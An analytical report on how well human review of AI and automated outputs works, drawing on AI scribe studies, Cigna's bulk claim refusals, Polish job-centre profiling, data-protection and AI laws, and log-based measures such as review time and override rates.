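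Working conditions probably affect how much checking clinicians do. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, analysed Reddit discussions among clinicians. Contributors linked problems with AI scribes to lack of time, pressure over billing and differences in personal checking habits. The researchers couldn't verify the accounts, and people with unusually good or bad experiences may be more likely to post.

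### Why missing facts are harder to spot

A clinician can catch a false statement by recognising that it's wrong, but to catch an omission they have to remember something that isn't in the draft.

Some of the clinicians interviewed at Irvine said they had to put pertinent negatives, meaning relevant symptoms the patient doesn't have, back into drafts. Suppose a patient with a bad headache tells her doctor that she has no fever and no stiff neck, and the draft leaves this out. Every sentence in the draft is true, and the note may seem complete to the doctor because she remembers the conversation. But a colleague who reads it the next day can't tell whether the patient had these symptoms, or whether anyone asked.

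Omissions are also common. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five scribes in which omissions accounted for about three-quarters of all errors. In the Davis pilot, physicians reported omissions in 18% of the drafts they rated and invented information in 11.5%. The true rate of omissions may be higher, since physicians could report only the ones they noticed.

But an omission is less likely to be dangerous than an invented statement. O'Kane and colleagues cite research that classified 44% of invented sentences and 16.7% of omissions as major errors, which could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

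Kuhn argues that omissions may be especially hard to detect, as do O'Kane and colleagues. Their reasoning is convincing, but they don't show how large the difference is, because they don't give catch rates for omissions and false statements. Biro and colleagues' results don't settle the question. Most of the physicians in their study failed to notice that a draft had overlooked a child's medical emergency, but most also missed a misspelled medicine name that was visible in the text.

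O'Kane and colleagues recommend reviewing notes with a checklist that includes the diagnosis, medication, consent and advice on when to seek further help. This could help clinicians catch omissions because it prompts them to look for facts missing from the draft. It would work best if clinicians used it before the draft had shaped their memory of the visit.

### The study behind the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

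Human review can remove many errors from clinical notes. O'Kane and colleagues report that, in a study of older technology, the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after review.

Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, examined 217 notes that doctors at two American health-care organisations dictated in 2016. The doctors decided what each note would say, and speech-recognition software typed their words. No generative AI selected or rephrased the content.

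A professional medical transcriptionist then edited each note before the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers measured errors at each stage against their own careful transcription of the recording.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's edit | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
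| After the doctor's review and signature | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists' edit cut the number of significant errors by 91%, and the doctors' review then cut the remainder by about half. In the AI scribe workflow that Kuhn describes, the draft goes straight to the clinician, so the overall fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is a poor guide to what a doctor's review achieves alone. The doctors' reduction of about half is more relevant, but those errors may have been harder to find, because a professional editor had already missed them.

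Many of the doctors reviewed their notes, adding information to 27% of them and removing some from 17%. But 16 signed notes contained the question marks and blanks that transcriptionists leave where they can't make out a word. In three of these, the missing word was clinically significant. Such marks are hard to miss when reading a note, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that some doctors may not have reviewed their notes thoroughly, or at all.

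The logged times would not have identified these doctors. The median time between a note's return and the doctor's signature was over 23 hours, and the longest was 146 days. Presumably the notes were waiting in a queue for most of that time.

Mistakes in dictated text may also be easier to notice than an AI scribe's mistakes. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated", which makes little sense in context. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, and O'Kane and colleagues warn that a polished note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough draft.

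Zhou and colleagues warned in 2018 that making doctors do all the editing could lead to more errors if they couldn't review their notes adequately. AI scribes can put doctors in that position. The studies in Melbourne, Davis and Irvine measured what doctors changed or what was wrong with the drafts, but none counted the errors left in the notes after doctors signed them.

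## Bulk approval of decisions about people, and what the law counts as review

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note has usually met the patient, but in insurance, public benefits and hiring, the person who approves a recommendation often knows only what is on the screen and has many similar cases waiting. Some organisations let reviewers approve dozens of cases at once. Several laws now set conditions for human review, and a log entry with only the reviewer's name and the time would meet few of them.

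### Fifty-four seconds per case

Suppose an insurer receives 4,000 claims a day. Software recommends paying or refusing each one, and a person must approve or change the recommendation. The insurer has ten reviewers, each with six working hours a day after breaks and meetings, so they have an average of 54 seconds per claim.

If a proper review takes six minutes, the team of ten can review 600 claims a day, or 15% of them. Reviewing all of them properly would take 67 people. The team would have a backlog of 3,400 claims at the end of Monday and 17,000 by the end of Friday.

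Reviewers also spend their time unevenly, which the average doesn't show. If they spend ten minutes on each of the 200 hardest claims, they have about 25 seconds for each of the others.

Claims have deadlines, so the insurer can't let the backlog grow. Every case arrives with a recommended answer already filled in, so reviewers can keep up by accepting the recommendations. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes the usual routine at large American health plans. Reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, look over the rest for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records a name and a timestamp. Knight was writing for CureIS Healthcare, which has a commercial interest in the problem, and gives no figures for how common the routine is.

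Reviewers can become more likely to approve an output when rejecting it takes slightly more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures that AI had extracted from tables of company emissions. According to a summary in digidai's *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* (2026), participants who had to type in the right value whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Many approval queues also make refusal harder, requiring one click to accept a recommendation but a written reason to refuse it.

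Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito calculates that if the reviewing workload grows by 30% a year, the extra time per claim gained by doubling the team's capacity is gone after 2.6 years. In the example, the insurer's review time would rise from 54 seconds per claim to 108, then fall back to 54.

Naito limits this argument to systems that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices. Job applications fit the description fairly well, since applicants can use AI to send more of them. Insurance claims fit it less well, because their number depends largely on how many members the insurer has, and each member pays a premium that could help fund reviewers. If reviewers have 54 seconds per claim, that is largely the insurer's choice.

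In hiring, the review queue may also leave people out. If software ranks 300 applicants and shows a recruiter the top 30, the log can contain 30 careful reviews and nothing about the other 270, whom the software has in effect rejected without human review.

### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The best-known case of bulk approval involves Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, and the documents put the average time at 1.2 seconds per claim.

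The software behind these refusals was called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It was rule-based and needed no machine learning. Cigna listed the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses, and the program picked out claims that didn't match the list. A medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, then signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

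The number of claims gives a rough check on the 1.2 seconds. According to an internal scorecard, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had an average of about 9.5 seconds for each. This upper limit doesn't depend on any measurement of review time, but it does depend on the scorecard, and Cigna didn't respond to detailed questions about the scorecard's numbers.

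The speed also seems to have been essential to the savings. Ordinary review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, expecting to refuse an extra 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. An individual review by a doctor could easily have cost more than that. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said reviewing each refusal by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

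Cigna disputes this account. It told the reporters that the system was built to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They write that the medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could approve the refusal if they agreed. They add that patients could appeal, and that Cigna's doctors would overturn a refusal if new information showed the test was necessary. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and says it is used for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments.

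The dispute is partly about what the doctor was supposed to do. A glance might be enough to confirm that a diagnosis code wasn't on a list, but software can do that more reliably than a doctor. To decide whether a particular patient needed a particular test, the doctor would normally have to look at the patient's records. Muney told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx refusals.

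A code may not show that a test was necessary, as one patient's case illustrates. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A Cigna medical director signed a letter refusing to pay for the test. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

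A single case can't show how often the refusals were wrong. The number of successful appeals wouldn't either, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, and no one would have a reason to open the other patients' files.

Cigna also set time targets for requests that doctors handled one by one. According to later ProPublica reporting, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation (a request to approve treatment in advance). Medical directors complained to a colleague that they couldn't do a good job in that time. Four minutes is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds but may still be too short for a complicated case.

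### What the court has decided so far

Cigna members sued the insurer in California in July 2023. The most important ruling so far is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). California law allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did make the decisions. The judge was not persuaded and wrote that a doctor who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even provide oversight of the algorithm.

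This statement about review time is based on the plaintiffs' allegations. At that stage of a lawsuit, the judge has to assume the allegations are true and ask whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The statement isn't a finding of fact, and it won't apply if Cigna later proves that its doctors took longer.

In the same ruling, however, the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits and found that three of the six couldn't sue over PxDx because it hadn't handled their claims. The evidence for this came from a Cigna medical officer, who stated that every PxDx refusal produces a particular kind of letter and that these three plaintiffs' claims had no such letters. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to contradict the company's files.

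Other patients face the same obstacle. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that insurers in several lawsuits have denied using an algorithm on the plaintiffs' claims, and that proving otherwise can be difficult. A patient who receives a refusal with a doctor's name on it cannot see how the doctor reached it.

The case has since moved to gathering evidence. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides asked in that filing for a schedule that would have them argue until March 2027 over whether the case can go ahead on behalf of all affected members. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. The court has not yet ruled on how long the doctors spent or whether PxDx was lawful. A similar case is under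 way in Connecticut.

### Job centres that changed 0.58% of results

Public bodies can have very low override rates even when staff see people one at a time. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups. Staff entered a person's details and answers to a set of questions, and the program calculated a profile that determined which kinds of help the person could get. The third group qualified for the least help. Staff could change the result.

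Staff changed only 0.58% of the computer-generated profiles of unemployed people, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch later attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

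If staff were correcting nearly all the errors, the program must have been wrong about fewer than 1% of people, which is hard to believe of a questionnaire about someone's job prospects. The override rate might understate how often staff disagreed with the program, though. An official who thought a result was wrong could have gone back and changed an answer, and the system would then have recorded a new profile with no override. Poland abolished the scheme in 2019.

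Like PxDx, the Polish program was simple software by today's standards. But the pressures on the reviewer came from the queue, the supervisor and the ready-made answer, and all three remain when a language model writes the recommendation.

### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR and UK law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

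Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, which gives employers a reason to add a recruiter who approves every rejection. They can then say that the article doesn't apply.

European data protection regulators tried to close this gap in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), which require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't escape the rule by fabricating human involvement.

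Under this test, an organisation would want evidence of what the reviewer could see and do, and some sign that reviews affect results. The team with 54 seconds per claim could easily show that it had authority, but would struggle to show that anyone had considered all the relevant data.

Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its staff had been involved in the decisions. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the human role was not much more than symbolic, because Uber had not made clear, among other things, what qualifications and knowledge the staff had. In California, by contrast, the plaintiffs lost their point because they couldn't see Cigna's files. The burden of proof can therefore matter as much as the definition of review.

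In *SCHUFA Holding* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated a score, which a bank then used in deciding whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Having a human make the final decision therefore doesn't necessarily exempt the earlier step from the law on automated decisions.

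Britain inherited Article 22 and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the organisation relied on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person) to reach the decision. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. People keep the right to be told about automated decisions, to respond, to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

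The Act doesn't specify a minimum review time or how often a reviewer should disagree. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, is more practical. As digidai's article summarises it, reviewers need manageable caseloads and enough knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge a decision, and the organisation should log overrides and the reasons for them. The caseload requirement is the closest to the capacity calculation, because an organisation can't set a manageable caseload without deciding how long a review should take.

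### What the EU's AI Act adds, from December 2027

The GDPR focuses on the decision, while the EU's AI Act mostly regulates the system and the people assigned to it. The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses, including software for hiring, deciding on public benefits, checking creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

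For most systems, neither article requires proof that a person examined a particular output. A company could train its reviewers well, give them a working override button and still send them 4,000 cases a day, though it would be hard to argue that they had the support they needed. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, where two qualified people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

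The record-keeping rules are similarly general. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organisation to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The logs are meant to help trace how the system worked and spot risks. Article 12 specifies what a log must contain about the reviewer only for biometric systems.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

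The Act may not cover either the Cigna program or the one in the Polish job centres. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which seems to describe Cigna's PxDx. Its list of high-risk insurance uses includes risk assessment and pricing, but not private insurers' decisions on claims. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers automated processing of any kind.

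### Colorado's presumption that a visible score had an influence

Colorado has gone furthest in specifying what evidence of review should look like. In May 2026, its General Assembly passed a law on automated decision-making technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan, housing or insurance. Organisations that use a covered tool must tell people about it, explain unfavourable results and, in many cases, offer a human review afterwards.

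Much therefore depends on what counts as a tool materially influencing a decision. The state's Department of Law adopted rules about this on 19 November 2026. Rule 6.2, as quoted by Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, presumes that a score, rank or recommendation materially influenced a decision if the organisation reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process", so an employer that says its manager ignored the score has to prove it.

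The rules list evidence that the employer can use:

- the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output;
- the decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- the decision-maker had the authority and the expertise for such a review;
- the employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

The rules also give the example of a hiring manager who looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who just hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut it.

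This approach is stricter than the October draft. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) says that in that draft the presumption applied when someone saw the output and the decision matched it. In the adopted text that Staney quotes, seeing the output is enough for the presumption to apply, and the employer can use a mismatch in its defence.

It makes sense to start from what the manager saw, because a manager who already knows the score is primed by it, like a nurse who hears the dose before checking it. The rule may also encourage independent checks, because an employer that hid the scores until the manager had decided would seem to avoid the presumption. Hiding them wouldn't help if the tool had already chosen whom the manager met. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains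 that using a tool to filter or narrow the information also counts as influence.

The last item on the list is the easiest to misuse. A manager who goes against the score shows some willingness to disagree, but an employer can produce this evidence by overruling the tool in a few cases where the outcome hardly matters.

The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated or did anything else wrong. An employer that rebuts it has fewer duties. One that can't must send a rejected applicant an explanation within 30 days. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer must complete it within 45 days without AI assistance. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026).

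The employer has to provide this review only where it is "commercially reasonable". The cost of review, the availability of qualified staff and the potential harm to the applicant all count. A company with too few reviewers could therefore cite that shortage as a reason not to review. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes that a company refusing review as commercially unreasonable needs specific evidence.

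None of this is in force yet. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the rules become final 20 days after publication. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and a court order has put enforcement on hold. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI company xAI is challenging the law and has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block it. The attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Nobody knows yet, therefore, how much evidence will be enough to rebut the presumption.

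### Arizona's rule for each refusal

Arizona has taken a narrower approach with House Bill 2175, a health insurance law in effect since July 2026. A medical director must individually review a refusal before the insurer rejects a claim or prior authorisation as medically unnecessary. According to Knight's article, the director must also exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

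On any natural reading, the word "individually" rules out signing 50 refusals with one click. Independent judgement is harder to verify, because a token review of each claim would leave the same record as a genuine one. An investigator would need to know what the doctor opened and preferably whether a second doctor would have reached the same conclusion from the same file.

The law covers only refusals, so an insurer can still let software approve claims unaided. That is sensible for patients, since a wrongly paid claim costs the insurer money but doesn't leave anyone with a bill. Reviewing only refusals also reduces the workload. If the software in the earlier example recommended refusing 10% of the 4,000 claims on medical grounds, the ten reviewers would have nine minutes for each refusal.

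| Law | What has to be true of the review | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Oversight is meaningful, by someone able to change the decision | Reviewers' qualifications and powers, and the data they considered |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Meaningful human involvement in taking the decision | The same, plus caseloads and reasons for overrides |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained people with authority can understand and reverse the output | System design, training records and logs |
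| Colorado's 2026 rules | Independent review of substantial other information, with enough time | Notes on what the decision-maker examined, and time available |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director individually reviews each refusal | Records of the file opened and the medical reasoning |

An organisation could produce much of this evidence without any real review. Training certificates and job descriptions show only what reviewers were able to do, and a note of the reasons for a decision is only as good as the reviewer's reading of the case. It is harder to say what short review times alone can prove.

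### Who takes the blame for an approval

All these laws rely on a human reviewer, and some critics think this can harm the reviewer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person in charge of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on this person, who may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

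One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that automation had also left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them when they most needed that practice.

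The argument also applies to the insurer's queue. When a reviewer approves a wrongful refusal after 25 seconds, the log identifies her but not the managers who chose the number of reviewers or the supplier whose software recommended the refusal.

Some evidence suggests that people do blame the human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility in AI-Human teams*, ran four experiments on loan decisions with 1,801 participants. According to digidai's article, participants held a person who worked with an AI more responsible than one who worked with another human, by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale. The difference is modest and reflects onlookers' judgments of imagined cases. An employer or a court might divide the blame differently.

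At Cigna, blame has fallen on both the doctors and the company. The reporters named the doctors with the most refusals, and van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's signature. But the lawsuit is against the company, and much of the article is about the executives who built the system. The doctors were also less helpless than Elish's pilots, because they had time to notice that they were refusing claims without opening the files, even if they could have lost their jobs for objecting.

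Defenders of named responsibility reply that people take more care when they have to answer for a decision. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* with students doing a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students told they would be accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation bias errors than the others. A reviewer has even less reason to open the file if nobody is responsible for the approval.

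The two arguments are compatible, because the students had the information and time they needed to check the aid, and accountability gave them a reason to use both. Accountability can't give more time or information to a reviewer with 25 seconds and no access to the medical file. The employees who signed thousands of mortgage affidavits put their own names on every one and still didn't read them. If held accountable, the reviewer with 25 seconds might slow down and miss her quota, or she might equally decide that agreeing with the software is the easiest choice to defend.

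It seems reasonable to hold reviewers responsible for cases they had the time, information and authority to decide differently. Responsibility for the rest lies mainly with whoever set the workload. An organisation could also log the name of the manager who decided how many cases each reviewer would get and how long a proper review should take.

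## What review time, override rates and edits can show

An analyst can use the logs from most review systems to work out how long a reviewer had an output open, how often reviewers reject or change outputs, and how much of the text they alter. Collecting these figures takes no extra work from the reviewers. Each figure can rule out some claims about a review, but none measures the share of errors that reviewers catch.

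### How long it takes to read 200 words

Review time is the logged time between opening an output and deciding on it. An auditor can compare it with the time needed just to read the text, which is the word count divided by reading speed. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At roughly 240 words a minute, a 200-word note takes 50 seconds to read. A clinician who approves it after eight seconds has had time to read about 32 words.

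Many people read faster than average, so 50 seconds would be an unfair cut-off for an individual. According to *Does reading speed matter?*, most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute. Researchers have confirmed comprehension in a laboratory at no more than 800 words a minute, and those readers saw the words one after another in the same spot, so they didn't have to move their eyes.

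| Reading speed (words a minute) | Time for a 200-word note |
|---|---|
| 175, the slow end of the usual range | 69 seconds |
| 240, about average | 50 seconds |
| 300, the fast end of the usual range | 40 seconds |
| 800, the laboratory ceiling | 15 seconds |

Reading the note in eight seconds would take 1,500 words a minute, nearly twice the laboratory ceiling, so the clinician can't have read all of it. An approval after 30 seconds is harder to interpret, because 400 words a minute is faster than most adults read, but a quick reader who skims the standard phrases might manage it.

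The minimum covers only reading the output, and checking it against a source takes longer. If the 200 words summarise a 2,000-word medical file, reading both takes about nine minutes at average speed. But a reviewer who searches the file for three dates needs much less time, so checking has no equally firm minimum.

A fast approval can also be legitimate. A reviewer who only has to confirm one name and one amount may need just eight seconds. Others will have already read the text elsewhere, like a clerk who checks paper invoices all week and records the approvals on Friday.

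The total amount of text a reviewer approves in a week doesn't depend on when he clicked, so it can be compared with reading speed even if he recorded all his approvals on Friday. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for 40 hours, without a break, gets through 2,880 notes of 200 words. If one person is logged as approving 12,000 such notes in a week, he would have had to read 1,000 words a minute for the full 40 hours, so many of those approvals can't have followed a full reading.

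### Time with the page open

A long review time is much weaker evidence of careful review than a short one is of cursory review. A clinician can open a note, take a four-minute phone call and then approve the note, and the log will record a review of more than four minutes.

Some hospital researchers have compared logged times with what clinicians were doing. *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) used screen recordings of 31 clinicians in a children's intensive care unit at Stanford, covering 91 working days (each clinician's day counted separately). A researcher watched the recordings and noted when each clinician logged in, stopped using the mouse and keyboard, and logged out.

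The log recorded login time very accurately, with a correlation of 0.98 with observed time, but each logged minute corresponded to only about 0.75 minutes of active use. On one day, the clinician was inactive for nearly 85% of the time.

Even 0.75 is probably too high, because Sinha and colleagues counted a pause as inactive only if it lasted until the system locked the screen, which took between 5 and 15 minutes depending on the workstation. If a doctor talked to a colleague for four minutes and then moved the mouse, all four minutes counted as active.

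Analysts often try to remove idle time by limiting how much of any gap between two logged actions counts as active. When Sinha and colleagues set the limit at one minute, the median active time fell to 10 minutes a day, compared with 47 in the recordings. This method can't distinguish reading from absence. If a doctor opens a note, reads it for three minutes without clicking and then signs it, only one minute counts, the same as if the doctor had been away from the screen.

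*Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies and found inactivity cut-offs ranging from five seconds to five minutes. Epic, a major supplier of hospital record software, uses the five-second cut-off, so 50 seconds of reading without a click could add almost nothing to the recorded active time. Of the 58 studies that measured active use, only 34 explained how they defined it or cited a paper that did. Eight of the 102 studies reported checking their measures against another source, and one of those eight used screen recordings.

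Log-based timings were closer to observed times in Yan, Husby and colleagues' *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2022). Observers timed 101 visits to nine primary care doctors, and the log-based timings differed from theirs by less than 0.8 minutes (48 seconds). The researchers had revised their calculations after comparing them with the observations, which explains some of this agreement. A 48-second difference hardly matters for the length of a visit, but it is about as long as it takes to read a 200-word note.

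Yan and colleagues use "black holes" to mean steps that leave no trace in the log, such as a doctor walking in and talking to the patient before touching the computer. They had to estimate these from the observed visits. Similarly, when a reviewer stops to think about a draft, the log doesn't record it.

Idle time can make a review look longer than it was but not shorter, so if the log's opening and approval times are right, the reviewer spent at most eight seconds on that screen before approving.

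### One override rate, many catch rates

The override rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that reviewers reject or change. It depends on the AI's error rate as well as on the reviewers. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Reviewers override a share *c* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the correct ones, so the override rate *o* is:

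*o* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, 5% of them wrong, and reviewers override 1%. The 100 overrides could all be among the 500 wrong outputs, all among the 9,500 correct ones, or split between the two.

| Where the 100 overrides fall | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on wrong outputs | 20% | 0% | 400 |
| 50 on wrong outputs, 50 on correct ones | 10% | 0.53% | 450 |
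| At random (5 wrong, 95 correct) | 1% | 1% | 495 |
| All on correct outputs | 0% | 1.05% | 500 |

A manager who knows only that reviewers override 1% can't tell these teams apart. But none of them has a catch rate above 20%, and that limit follows from the formula. The false alarms, (1 − *e*)*f*, can't be less than zero, so *ec* can't be more than *o*. Dividing by *e* gives:

*c* ≤ *o*/*e*

If reviewers override 1% of AI outputs and 5% are wrong, they catch at most 20% of the errors. Out of 10,000 outputs, 500 would be wrong, and the reviewers would approve at least 400 of those even if every override was correct.

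By the same reasoning, the false alarm rate is at most *o*/(1 − *e*), or about 1.05% here. A low override rate is therefore good evidence that reviewers rarely override correct outputs.

An organisation can replace the limit with an estimate by also checking whether the overrides were justified. If 60 of the 100 were justified, the reviewers caught 60 of the 500 errors, or 12%. Re-examining those 100 cases is far less work than re-examining all 10,000.

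*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers AI systems that write, defend and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing its outputs. That conclusion isn't justified when the operator has seen only a few outputs. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a batch of 20 has about an 82% chance of containing no errors, in which case the operator should approve all 20. The chance that 1,000 outputs contain no errors is about 1 in 23,000. An operator who approved all 1,000 almost certainly approved at least one wrong output, but may still have read every one.

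### Where the error rate has to come from

The limit is only as accurate as the figure for *e*, and the organisation can't get that figure from its own overrides. If it counts overrides as the AI's errors, *e* equals *o*, and the formula gives only the trivial limit of 100% for the catch rate.

Independent auditors avoid this by judging a random sample of all the outputs, including those that reviewers approved, without seeing the reviewers' decisions. The supplier's test results are a poor substitute, because the supplier probably tested the system on different cases.

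A small audit can set a rough upper limit on the share of errors reviewers catch. If auditors find 20 errors in 400 outputs, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. If reviewers override 1% of outputs, the highest possible catch rate is then between 13% and 30%. This range is wide, but it is enough to reject a claim that reviewers catch most errors.

Auditors and reviewers also need to use the same definition of an error. If auditors count clumsy wording as an error but reviewers are told to ignore it, *e* rises and the limit is unfairly low. The log also has to include corrections made in other ways, such as changing an answer in the Polish job centres' questionnaire.

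The approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts doesn't limit what share of bad commands users could be catching unless someone also measures how many commands they should have refused.

A higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean better oversight. In *Beyond Accuracy*, language models acted as the overseers, and some were given a detailed trace of the work they were judging. With the trace, missed errors fell from 7 to 0 per 1,000 items, half of which were flawed, while false alarms rose from 195 to 300. The override rate therefore rose from about 69% to 80%, but 105 of the 112 extra rejections were of correct work. That change is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

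People can also override AI more often without their overrides becoming more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which the AI's explanations highlighted either gender or information relevant to the task. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

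### What 228 evaluators did with written reasons

Some organisations report how often reviewers agree with the AI, which for a yes-or-no decision is just 100% minus the override rate. A field experiment shows why a rise in agreement can be a bad sign.

For *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. They recruited 72 experts and 156 community screeners to decide which of 48 real entries to a health competition should go on to the next round. Under randomly assigned conditions, the screeners made decisions without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with both a recommendation and a written reason for it.

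Random assignment let the researchers separate the effect of the written reasons from the quality of the advice. Adding an explanation doesn't make a recommendation more correct, so if people then follow the recommendation more often, the explanation has persuaded them.

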